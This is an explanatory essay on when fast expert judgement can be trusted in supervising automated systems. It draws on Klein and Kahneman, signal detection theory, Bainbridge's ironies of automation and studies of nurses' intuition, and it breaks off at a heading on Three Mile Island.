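# When expert intuition can be trusted in supervising automated systems

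## When fast judgement is a skill and when it is a guess

A supervisor of an automated system monitors it and can stop, correct or overrule it. Pilots supervise autopilots, operators supervise power plants, radiologists read X-rays that software has already marked, and office workers approve the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. They all have to judge whether the machine is right, often in seconds. Psychologists call such a fast judgement an intuition. It comes to mind without effort, usually without awareness of the cues behind it. Deliberation is slow, effortful reasoning that uses limited attention and can check or replace an intuition.

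Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust intuition. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, a school Gary Klein helped to found, study experienced people at work, such as fire commanders and nurses, and tend to admire their quick judgements. Researchers in the heuristics and biases tradition, which Daniel Kahneman helped to found, study mental shortcuts and tend to find errors. After several years of looking for points of disagreement, Klein and Kahneman published a joint paper in 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, and reported that they agreed about most of what mattered. They argued that an intuition deserves trust when the person formed it in a setting where it could be learned. For a supervisor, this depends on whether the machine's failures give visible signs and whether the supervisor has had practice and feedback in reading them. In practice, it also matters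 whether there is time to check.

### Two kinds of thinking

The dual-process account divides thinking into fast automatic processes and slow controlled ones. Many writers call these System 1 and System 2. Others prefer Type 1 and Type 2, because "system" wrongly suggests that each kind of thinking happens in a single part of the brain.

The standard illustration is a puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once. But if the ball costs ten cents the bat costs $1.10, and the two together cost $1.20. The right answer is five cents. The psychologist Shane Frederick studied puzzles of this sort, and Kahneman and Klein put the share of wrong answers to this one at about 50% among students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard and up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities. Those students could all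 have done the addition that exposes the mistake. They did not do it, because the first answer felt good enough. (Researchers have since given puzzles of the same type to people who use chatbots.)

Theorists differ on how the two kinds of thinking combine. In one version they run side by side and compete. In the other, which Kahneman favoured, intuition supplies a default answer and deliberation steps in only some of the time. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, boil both versions down to a single number, α, the probability that deliberation controls the choice. The chance that a person picks option x is then

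P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x) / W + α × b(x),

where w(x) is the intuitive pull of x, W is the total pull of all the options, and b(x) is 1 if x is the best option and 0 if it is not. Suppose that "ten cents" pulls nine times as hard as "five cents" and that a person deliberates 30% of the time. The chance of the right answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3, or 37%. The simple form of the model takes deliberation to be always right, which it is not, but it does separate two ways of helping a supervisor: better intuitions, or more frequent checks.

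Several psychologists think it is a mistake to divide thinking into fast and slow. Textbooks describe fast thinking as unconscious, effortless, unintended and uncontrollable, and slow thinking as the opposite. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) reply that nobody has shown that these traits go together. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays their counterexample, which uses the bat-and-ball problem. The ten-cent answer is uncontrollable, since no experimental manipulation has made people think first of eight cents or thirteen, but it is also intentional, since it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem.

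Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, had already conceded much of this, but they keep one distinction between two types of thinking. Type 2 thinking needs working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind, and it allows people to reason about hypothetical cases. Type 1 thinking runs automatically once something triggers it. It is often fast and unconscious, among other things, but those features are not part of its definition. As evidence, they cite experiments in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. People accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and only 10% when it was not. Under time pressure, or with a second task loading their memory, they relied even more on belief and less on logic. If the pressure had only made the task harder, their answers should have become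 closer to guesses.

Melnikoff and Bargh were not persuaded. They wrote that a defining trait that correlates with nothing else cannot be used to predict anything. They also quoted later papers in which the defenders still describe Type 1 as fast and Type 2 as slow.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, disputes a different assumption, that intuition cannot produce some correct answers. Early experiments seemed to support it, because people under time pressure gave fewer of the answers thought to require deliberation. Later and larger studies often found small effects or none. In research on generosity, for example, limiting deliberation raised the share of generous choices by 3.1% on average. De Neys also relies on experiments in which, as the philosopher Aliya Dewey describes them, people must answer very fast and then get plenty of time to reconsider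 and answer again. De Neys takes the results to mean that people can reach sound answers in the fast stage. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber go further. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their view as holding that reasoning is itself a form of intuition, applied to reasons, and that the biases people blame on intuition belong to reasoning.

The dispute matters less for supervision than its intensity suggests. Checking a machine's answer takes time and attention, and supervisors have limited amounts of both. None of the objections refutes this, and most research on supervision requires no stronger claim.

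Evans and Stanovich say that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about their field is the belief that fast thinking causes errors and slow thinking produces correct answers. In their view, whether fast thinking goes wrong depends on the environment. A benign environment contains useful cues that people have practised responding to until they do so automatically, and nobody in it exploits those responses. A hostile environment lacks such cues, or contains other people who arrange the cues to their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket designers do.

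### How intuition becomes skill

The study of skilled intuition began with chess. Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces on sight, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings stored information to the expert's mind, and that information supplies the answer. Small children identify a dog in the same way, as do nurses who sense an infection in a newborn before the blood test shows it.

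In 1985, Klein and two colleagues studied how people decide when there is no time to compare options. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports their interviews with 26 fire officers, who had 23 years of experience on average. The officers described difficult incidents from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over each point where the officer could have acted differently, 156 in all. Most of the decisions had taken less than a minute, and the officers compared options in fewer than 12% of the decisions. In 127 cases they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew the usual response, and many denied having made a decision at all.

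One officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the centre of the fire at the back and turned a hose on it. The water had less effect than it should have, so he backed off and tried again. He then noticed that the room was becoming very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement beneath them. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues suggest instead that he was reacting to a mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the weak effect of the water, and the pattern he knew from earlier fires.

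The team used these interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert recognises a situation, thinks of one course of action and tests it by imagining it carried out. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, sets out the later version. The decision maker first asks whether the situation is familiar and, if it is not, looks for more information. Recognition provides the cues that deserve attention, expectations about what will happen next, plausible goals and a typical action. If events violate the expectations, the decision maker reassesses the situation. Otherwise, the decision maker imagines carrying out the action, then goes ahead if it would work, adjusts it if it would nearly work, or considers the next most typical action if it would fail.

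A rescue on a highway overpass illustrates the sequence. A semi-conscious woman hung face down over a metal support while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander thought of the standard harness, imagined fastening it, and saw that turning her over would endanger everybody. He considered a rescue strap and rejected it for the same reason. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckle from behind. All this took less than a minute. The belt was too big for her and she slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. Recognition had given the commander a workable option in time, though he realised afterwards that a plain rope would have done the job better.

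Klein describes the model as a blend of intuitive pattern matching and deliberate mental simulation. Pattern matching alone would be too risky because it sometimes produces flawed options, and full analysis would be too slow because fires grow exponentially. He and others tested a prediction of the model on chess players and found that the first moves the players thought of were much better than chance.

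The fire study has limits. It relies on officers' memories of events, some more than five years old, and the researchers often inferred the alternatives themselves. They had no formal measure of whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. Above all, they did not grade the decisions, so the interviews show that experts decide by recognition but not how often recognition is right. One incident in the set, a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week, was so unlike anything the local crews knew that they conferred for hours and eventually brought in consultants.

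### Intuitions from shortcuts

People without relevant experience have intuitions too. Kahneman and Klein explain many of them by attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. When people are told that Julie, who is about to graduate, could read fluently at the age of four, most immediately think of an average grade as impressive as her early reading. Early reading and later grades are only weakly related, so the sensible guess is much closer to the average student's grade.

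Anchoring works through memory as well. If a researcher first asks whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people think of expensive makes and then give high estimates. If the researcher says $30,000 instead, they think of cheaper cars. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two sets of estimates to differ by about $35,000, half the difference between the anchors. People who have just shown the effect confidently deny it. A supervisor who sees the machine's answer before forming her own is in a similar position. Designers sometimes respond with cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes people think before they accept a machine's answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first.

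A guess of this kind feels the same as expert recognition. Both come to mind as a single answer without an explanation. Confidence does not distinguish them either, because it rises when the information is consistent, even if the information is poor. Weak, repetitive evidence can therefore make people very certain. Kahneman experienced this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how he would do. Reports from the training school showed that the forecasts were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted, and he named it the illusion of validity.

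### What an environment has to teach

Kahneman and Klein therefore advise evaluating an intuitive judgement by the judge's history rather than the judge's confidence. Skilled intuition can develop only if two conditions hold.

Fast judgement can be a skill only if the environment contains valid cues. Cue validity is how reliably an observable sign goes with the outcome being judged. A building about to collapse probably gives early signs, even if nobody can list them. There are probably no such signs of how a share price will move, because if public information predicted the price, buyers and sellers would already have acted on it. Cues can be valid without being certain, and poker counts as a high-validity game because good players win over time even though they lose many hands.

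People must also have a chance to learn the cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Without that practice, they can be right only by luck. Chess masters are said to need about 10,000 hours, but most skills need far less. Children, for example, don't have to see thousands of animals to tell dogs from cats.

Feedback can also be misleading and teach people wrong intuitions. Robin Hogarth called a setting where this happens a "wicked environment". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. The physician examined patients' tongues by touch without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself, and each case he caused seemed to confirm his skill.

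Skill of this kind is also patchy. The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions and found good performance among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they believe it is the norm among professionals. People with fractionated expertise have real skill in some tasks of their job and none in others, and no clear inner sense of which tasks are which.

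Klein and Kahneman differ slightly in emphasis here. Klein stresses that real experts notice when a case fits no familiar pattern, as the officer above the basement fire did. Weather forecasters and engineers, who work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, often decline questions outside their field. Kahneman is thinking of financiers and psychotherapists, who get plenty of feedback on the short term but very little on the long term, and who carry their confidence over from one to the other. Both descriptions can be true, because the people in Klein's examples worked in environments that showed them the limits of their knowledge.

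Kahneman and Klein partly admit a weakness in their account, which is that people cannot always tell beforehand whether an environment is valid. When Philip Tetlock began his long study of political forecasters, it was not obvious whether theirs was. It took about fifteen years to become clear that experts forecast distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. The two research traditions also measure expertise differently. Naturalistic researchers compare a professional with her best colleagues, while Kahneman's tradition compares her with the best possible use of the same information. By the second standard, a clinician who easily outperforms a novice can still do worse than a formula.

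### When algorithms do better

Formulas often predict better than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction. Algorithms did better in 63 studies, people did better in eight, and the two were about equal in 65. Part of the reason is that an algorithm applies the same rule every time. In a study published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg took the diagnoses that 29 clinicians had made from personality tests and built a statistical model of each clinician. Most of the models diagnosed new cases more accurately than the clinicians they were based on, even though the models had no information that the clinicians lacked.

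Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly outperform people under two conditions. The first is when cues are weak, because people have trouble finding them and cannot use them consistently. The second is when cues are so strong that the task is almost entirely predictable, as with the automatic trains at airports, because people have occasional lapses of attention. Between these extremes, people generally find the available cues if the cues are good and feedback is rapid. An algorithm also needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the cost, and an environment that does not change and make it obsolete.

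Kahneman and Klein hold that people must keep supervising algorithms that replace human judgement, because the world may change. They add that this supervision is hard to maintain, since people become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge, but they do not take the problem further.

### Judging a machine's errors

Both conditions are harder to meet for a supervisor than for someone who does the work directly. Years of practice teach an expert the cues to the state of a patient, a fire or a chess position, but a supervisor needs cues that the machine has got that state wrong. An expert who does a task well may have no skill in spotting a machine's errors in it and, as with any fractionated expertise, may not notice that she lacks it.

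Lending is one example. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms should do this job because few borrowers default and the signs are faint. An experienced loan officer supervising such an algorithm would learn nothing from much of her experience and the wrong lesson from some of it. She may not find out for years that the algorithm approved a bad loan, and she never finds out that it rejected someone who would have repaid, because that applicant got no loan. When she blocks a good loan on a hunch, it looks to her like a bad loan avoided.

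Even with perfect feedback, the supervisor of a reliable machine gets little practice at spotting errors. If she reviews 50 decisions a day and the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, she sees an error every 20 working days on average. If it errs once in 10,000, she sees one every 200 days, which is most of a working year. If only half the errors are discovered, the average time between discovered errors doubles to 40 and 400 days. The average interval in days is 1 / (n × p × s), where n is the number of decisions a day, p is the machine's error rate and s is the share of errors discovered. The last column below assumes 220 working days a year.

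| Machine's error rate | Working days between errors | Working days between known errors, if half come to light | Time to meet 100 known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 4 | about 2 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 40 | about 18 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 400 | about 180 years |

These are averages, and the number of errors each supervisor sees would vary widely by chance. At one error in 10,000, more than a third of supervisors would see none in 200 working days. A handful of examples may be enough to learn from if the machine always fails in the same obvious way. Learning takes longer if each failure is different, or if an update changes how the machine fails so that earlier examples no longer help.

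### Relying on the machine, and deciding when to object

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person acts wrongly by following the system's output. Experiments in simulated cockpits have produced both. Complacency means monitoring a system less than its risk of failure warrants, so someone who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails may be dividing her attention sensibly. Usage of these terms varies. Kahneman and Klein use "automation bias" for a growing passivity that is closer to complacency as defined here.

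Signal detection theory gives separate measures of a supervisor's sensitivity, which is how well she tells wrong output from right, and her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she objects. If H is the share of machine errors she objects to and F is the share of correct outputs she objects to, then sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to object.

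The two quantities interact with prevalence, the share of cases in which the target is present. Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. If the machine errs once in 1,000 outputs, she will raise about 50 false alarms for at most one real error, so roughly one objection in 57 is justified. Her colleagues will soon point this out, and she can respond by requiring stronger evidence before she objects. If she cuts her false alarms to one in 1,000 correct outputs with no change in sensitivity, she will catch fewer than half of the errors. Her ability to detect errors is the same and only her threshold has moved, though to others this can look like carelessness or a loss of skill. Better training in the cues would raise d′, whereas telling her to be more vigilant would probably just move the threshold back and bring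 back the false alarms.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Long before most of these experiments, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the supervisor's predicament in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed chemical plants and flight decks. In her account, a designer who regards human operators as unreliable tries to eliminate them by automating as many tasks as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer found too hard to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

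People lose skill when a machine does the work that kept them in practice, a loss usually called deskilling. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator makes very few adjustments when changing the setting of a process, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Under an inexperienced operator, it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often. Deskilling also occurs in medicine. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which experienced endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths without AI help once they had got used to having it. Bainbridge argues that the loss matters more because people take over when something has already gone wrong, and the work then demands more skill than usual.

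The operator also loses touch with the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor called in by an alarm has not had that preparation, and must either act on very little information or spend time gathering more.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was a worse problem than taking over. According to vigilance studies she cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, no one can follow the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant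 uses it to decide faster than a person can and to take more into account. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," since the supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable and may have no good basis for doing so.

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. She argued that machines should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until operators can no longer control it. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. She warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep people alert, since they would stop trusting it. Operators should practise handling rare faults on a simulator instead.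 Because the most successful systems rarely need a person to intervene, they may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper was a short argument that drew on other people's studies and reported no new experiment. Later research has supported much of it. *Ironies of Automation*, a later tribute that borrows her title, traces her influence through work on automation bias, complacency and skill loss, and describes accidents that raise the same issues. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley restates her central point as a conundrum in which more reliable automation makes the people overseeing it less likely to know what they need to know and be able to take over. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a related complaint that human factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to control, although few of their solutions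 would work if people did not adapt.

The psychologist Robert Patterson argued in 2017 that intuition has a place in supervising automated systems. *Intuitive Cognition*, a paper he co-wrote that year, asks what makes intuition effective in Klein's model of expert decisions, and he applied the idea to automation in a separate review. He held that people do most of their reasoning intuitively, so models of how people and machines share work should start from there instead of assuming that a supervisor analyses every output. For a designer, this means showing the machine's condition as a pattern that people can learn to recognise, and not only as figures they must interpret. The proposal fits what the fire commanders did, but Kahneman and Klein's conditions still apply. If the display carries no valid sign that the machine is failing, practice with it will make supervisors faster and more confident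 but no more accurate.

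## Nurses who sense that a patient is getting worse

Hospital ward nurses provide some of the best evidence for trusting fast judgement. They spend more time with patients than doctors do, and often report sensing that someone is getting worse before any measurement shows it. They also supervise machines, because they must decide whether a monitor's alarm or a computer's risk score is right about a patient.

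### Infection in newborns

In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a study of nurses who cared for premature and very sick babies in neonatal intensive care. These nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but Kahneman and Klein report that the nurses could not at first describe how. The researchers therefore interviewed them using the critical decision method, which Klein's team had used with fire officers. They went back through real incidents to find out what the nurse had noticed and suspected at each stage. The researchers inferred from these accounts which cues the nurses relied on, because people often cannot explain accurately why they made a decision.

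Some of the cues and patterns from the interviews had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Temperature is one sign that can differ. Newborns with an infection are more likely to be cold than feverish because they regulate their temperature poorly, according to a nursing textbook from WTCS, Wisconsin's technical college system.

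Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for new neonatal nurses, which spread widely through the profession. Mary Patterson, Militello and colleagues later used the same kind of interview to design simulator training on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection (*Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training for Early Recognition*, 2016). They wanted to replace some of the practice new doctors lost when hospitals cut their hours.

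In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) applied the method to necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed 20–40% of the babies who developed it. She interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts and five who had worked in neonatal intensive care for one to three years. She asked them for a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, one in which they had wrongly suspected it, and one in which they had missed it.

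The early signs include a swelling belly, vomiting and hidden blood in the stool. Almost all of them have a harmless explanation when they occur alone, and most babies show some of them at some point. Experienced nurses therefore looked for combinations. When they saw one or two digestive signs, they became suspicious and looked for signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity. If they found those too, they usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge. If they saw a late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, they called a doctor immediately. Nursing textbooks of the time often listed the signs without separating early from late.

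A rough calculation shows why combinations of signs help. Suppose 5% of babies on a unit have the disease, and each early sign is twice as common in those babies as in the others. One sign raises the probability of disease to about 10%. If the signs occur independently, four of them raise it to about 46%.

As with the fire officers, the interviews show what nurses notice but not how often they are right. An interview about an infection that a nurse caught early leaves out any healthy babies who also worried her. According to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, experienced and novice nurses were to evaluate the 1993 study's description of nurses' decisions. This would test whether nurses recognised the description, not whether the cues predicted infection. Militello asked each nurse about one wrong hunch and one missed case, but these cannot give an error rate. She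 was also surprised to find few differences between her two groups. This may be because even the less experienced nurses had spent at least two years in nursing.

### How often worried nurses are right

To measure how accurate a nurse's worry is, researchers have to record it before anyone knows the outcome. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues did this in *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), on four adult units with 100 beds at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses rated each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift, where 2 or more meant that the patient was deteriorating, and updated the rating when their view changed. The study covered 3,185 patients over 31,159 patient-shifts.

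Nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the ratings examined each record, and a majority agreed with the nurse in 380 cases, or 77%. By this standard, nurses in their first year were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for those with more experience. These figures are of little use for estimating how many deteriorations the nurses missed, because the reviewers looked only at cases that a nurse had flagged. A deterioration that nobody noticed and that passed without an emergency would not appear in the data.

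Romero-Brufau and colleagues also checked the ratings against transfers to intensive care. The risk of a transfer was 0.15% per patient-day overall, 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a rating of 4. The ratings ranked patients very well. A patient who was transferred within a day had at least a 92% chance of having a higher rating than a patient who was not, counting ties as half. But transfers were so rare that even after the highest rating, about 94 patients in 100 were not transferred within a day.

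The nurses' worry also affected the outcomes. When a rating rose to 3 during a shift, nurses called a doctor or another senior clinician in 97% of cases. A call can lead to a transfer, which makes the worry look more accurate than it was. It can also lead to early treatment that makes a transfer unnecessary, so a justified worry looks like a false alarm.

*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale with the National Early Warning* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) compared a short scale, filled in by nurses and designed to capture their intuition, with the National Early Warning Score, a formula that British physicians developed to grade illness from vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. Of 313 patients on medical, surgical and geriatric wards, ten had one of the serious events that the study used as its main outcome. The nurses' scale had a sensitivity of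 90% and a specificity of 92.7%, while the score had a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 97.4%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases detected, which is H in signal detection theory, and specificity is 1 − F. The table converts these figures into numbers of patients and into the two measures of signal detection.

| | Nurse intuition scale | National Early Warning Score |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings among the 10 patients with a serious event | 9 | 3 |
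| Warnings among the 303 other patients | about 22 | about 8 |
| Share of warnings that were right | about 29% | about 27% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The nurses gave more false alarms but caught three times as many serious events, and about the same share of their warnings were right. Their higher d′ suggests that they were better at telling the two groups apart, not just quicker to raise an alarm. But they caught nine of only ten events, so their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

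A nurse's advantage over such a score probably comes from information the score lacks. For example, a patient having a heart attack can have a low score and still need emergency care, according to the commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* (2024). *When Nurses Worry* (2025), an analysis of how nurses and researchers use the concept of worry, describes nurses becoming concerned when neither vital signs nor test results indicate a problem.

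It is harder to know how much of this accuracy comes from intuition. Nurses who rate their worry usually know the vital signs too, and may have thought about them carefully. Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate intuition from deliberate reasoning. They argue that pattern recognition must contribute something, because the ratings did better than most published warning scores. That is reasonable, although a nurse could also do better than a score by reasoning deliberately about things the score leaves out. Workload may also affect how worried nurses feel, but the retrospective study *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (2025) did not measure it.

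### A warning score based on nurses' behaviour

A worried nurse still has to get someone else to act. At the Mayo Clinic, clinicians came to the bedside only 38% of the time when a nurse's rating rose to 3, and 43% of the time when it rose to 4. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, note that other staff rarely read the concerns nurses enter in electronic records. With paper charts, a nurse could flag a concern by circling a number in red or putting a coloured sheet at the front.

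The CONCERN early warning system is an attempt to make that worry visible. Worried nurses check on a patient more often, so the score depends mainly on how often and when staff record observations, and much less on what they record. For example, taking vital signs in the middle of the night counts as a sign of concern, as does withholding a scheduled drug. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describe how a statistical formula turns 12 hours of such records into a green, yellow or red score. They chose a simple type of formula partly because clinicians wanted to see the reasons for a score. In tests on past records, CONCERN was about as accurate as a widely used score based on vital signs, but detected deterioration 42 hours earlier.

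Rossetti's team then ran a year-long randomised trial in 74 hospital units across two health systems and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They randomised units instead of individual patients because clinicians move around the hospital and could have carried the effect from one group to the other. Staff on the intervention units saw the coloured score in their patient list, while staff on the other units gave usual care without it.

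Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) reports the main results from 33,024 hospital stays with the score and 27,869 without it. With the score, the risk of death was 35.6% lower and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely. Stays were more than half a day shorter on average, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

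Staff acting earlier could explain why transfers rose while deaths fell. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, takes this view in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, though she also asks whether all the transferred patients would have needed rescuing.

The trial is strong evidence that showing staff this score helps patients, but weaker evidence about intuition. A nurse may take extra readings because a patient's blood pressure has dropped or because a doctor asked for them, and neither requires a hunch. Gleason points out that a worried relative, a technician or a medical student can also prompt extra charting. The trial compared the score with usual care, so it does not show whether a score based on vital signs would have worked as well if shown to the same staff in the same place. Charting habits also differ between units and between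 nurses, and a nurse on a busy shift may enter her readings long after she took them. If nurses learn that extra charting gets a patient flagged red, some may use it to call for help. Gleason thinks that could make the system more effective, but it would also change the behaviour the formula depends on.

Warning systems before CONCERN had less success. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues, published in 2013, with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. A formula identified patients at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care, and its alerts were highly specific. The hospital sent the alerts to the nurse manager in real time, but the flagged patients were just as likely to die or move to intensive care as similar patients whose alerts nobody received. An accurate warning has no effect if the person who gets it already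 knows the patient is getting worse, or cannot get the treatment changed. CONCERN informed doctors as well as nurses, and its warnings were meant to come earlier, which may explain the different result, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to be sure.

### Alerts that staff learn to ignore

Nurses also have to judge alarms from machines. After hearing too many false alarms, they may respond less, a tendency called alarm fatigue. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are one source of false alarms. *Symbiosis of Nurse and Machine Through Fuzzy Logic* (Bosque, 1992) reported that babies' movements caused false oximeter alarms up to 29% of the time, and described an alarm designed to distinguish real drops in oxygen from movement.

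Ignoring such alarms is partly a sensible response to experience. Each time a nurse silences an alarm and nothing happens, she learns that this alarm is a weak cue. But a real emergency may sound exactly the same, and she will have learned to respond slowly. Making alarms more accurate and less frequent helps. CONCERN's designers set its thresholds so that only 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow. On a ward of 30 patients, that usually means one red score at most and six or seven yellow ones.

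A high share of correct overrides is poor evidence that a nurse is good at judging sepsis alerts. Suppose that 2% of patients have sepsis, and that software flags 80% of them along with 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, it will give 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. A nurse who dismisses every alert without looking at the patient will be right 86% of the time, but will miss all 16 cases that the software found. A hospital that wants to know how well its nurses judge alerts must also count how many correct alerts they accept.

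It is also hard to find out afterwards whether an alert was correct. If a nurse accepts it, the patient may receive antibiotics and recover, whether or not there was a serious infection. A positive blood culture can confirm the infection, but many cases will stay uncertain.

Nurses and early warning scores may work best together if they make different mistakes. At one Dutch hospital, a score was useful for deciding which patients to check, because it picked out some whom nurses alone might have missed or recognised too late. Among patients with high scores, though, the nurses' own assessment predicted who needed treatment better than the score did, which made it useful for deciding what to do next.

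### Learning from patients and from machines

Ward nursing meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions better than most work. Deterioration produces many visible signs. A Dutch scale of nurses' worry lists changes in breathing, circulation and mental state, as well as shivering, agitation, pain, a recovery not going as expected, and the patient's own sense that something is wrong. Nurses see many patients, and they often find out within hours or days whether their concern was justified. At the Mayo Clinic, the clear difference in accuracy was between nurses in their first year and the rest. This finding and Militello's small comparison suggest that nurses may learn much of the skill in a year or two, although the difference could also arise if less able nurses leave the job early.

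The feedback is far from perfect. A nurse who calls for help in time may never learn whether the patient would have recovered anyway. If a doctor dismisses her concern without examining the patient, she learns how the doctor reacted but not whether she was right.

Nurses can check a machine against the patient, an advantage that many other supervisors of automated systems lack, though skill with patients is different from skill in spotting a machine's errors. If a monitor shows a baby's oxygen falling while the baby is pink and breathing normally, a nurse can check whether the sensor has slipped and usually has time to take another reading. *Putting the pieces together* (Rönnberg, Brulin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar habit in interviews with 37 Swedish anaesthesia staff about deciding when to remove a patient's breathing tube. One anaesthesiologist had at first looked only at the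 monitors, for fear of missing something, but came to treat them as an addition to observing the patient. The study did not measure how often such judgements were right.

The check works only if the nurse and the machine rely on different information. CONCERN gets much of its information from nurses' charting. If a nurse fails to notice that a patient is getting worse, she will probably chart as usual and the score may stay green. Her colleagues could then mistake the green score for independent evidence that the patient is stable.

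## Control-room operators, from Three Mile Island to simulator experiments

Operators in a nuclear control room cannot look inside the reactor, so they judge its state from instruments and can check one instrument only against others. In the early hours of 28 March 1979, an experienced crew at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misjudged the state of a reactor for more than two hours. Two official investigations reconstructed what the crew saw and did. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny reported in October 1979, and an inquiry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in 1980.

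### A leak that looked like too much water

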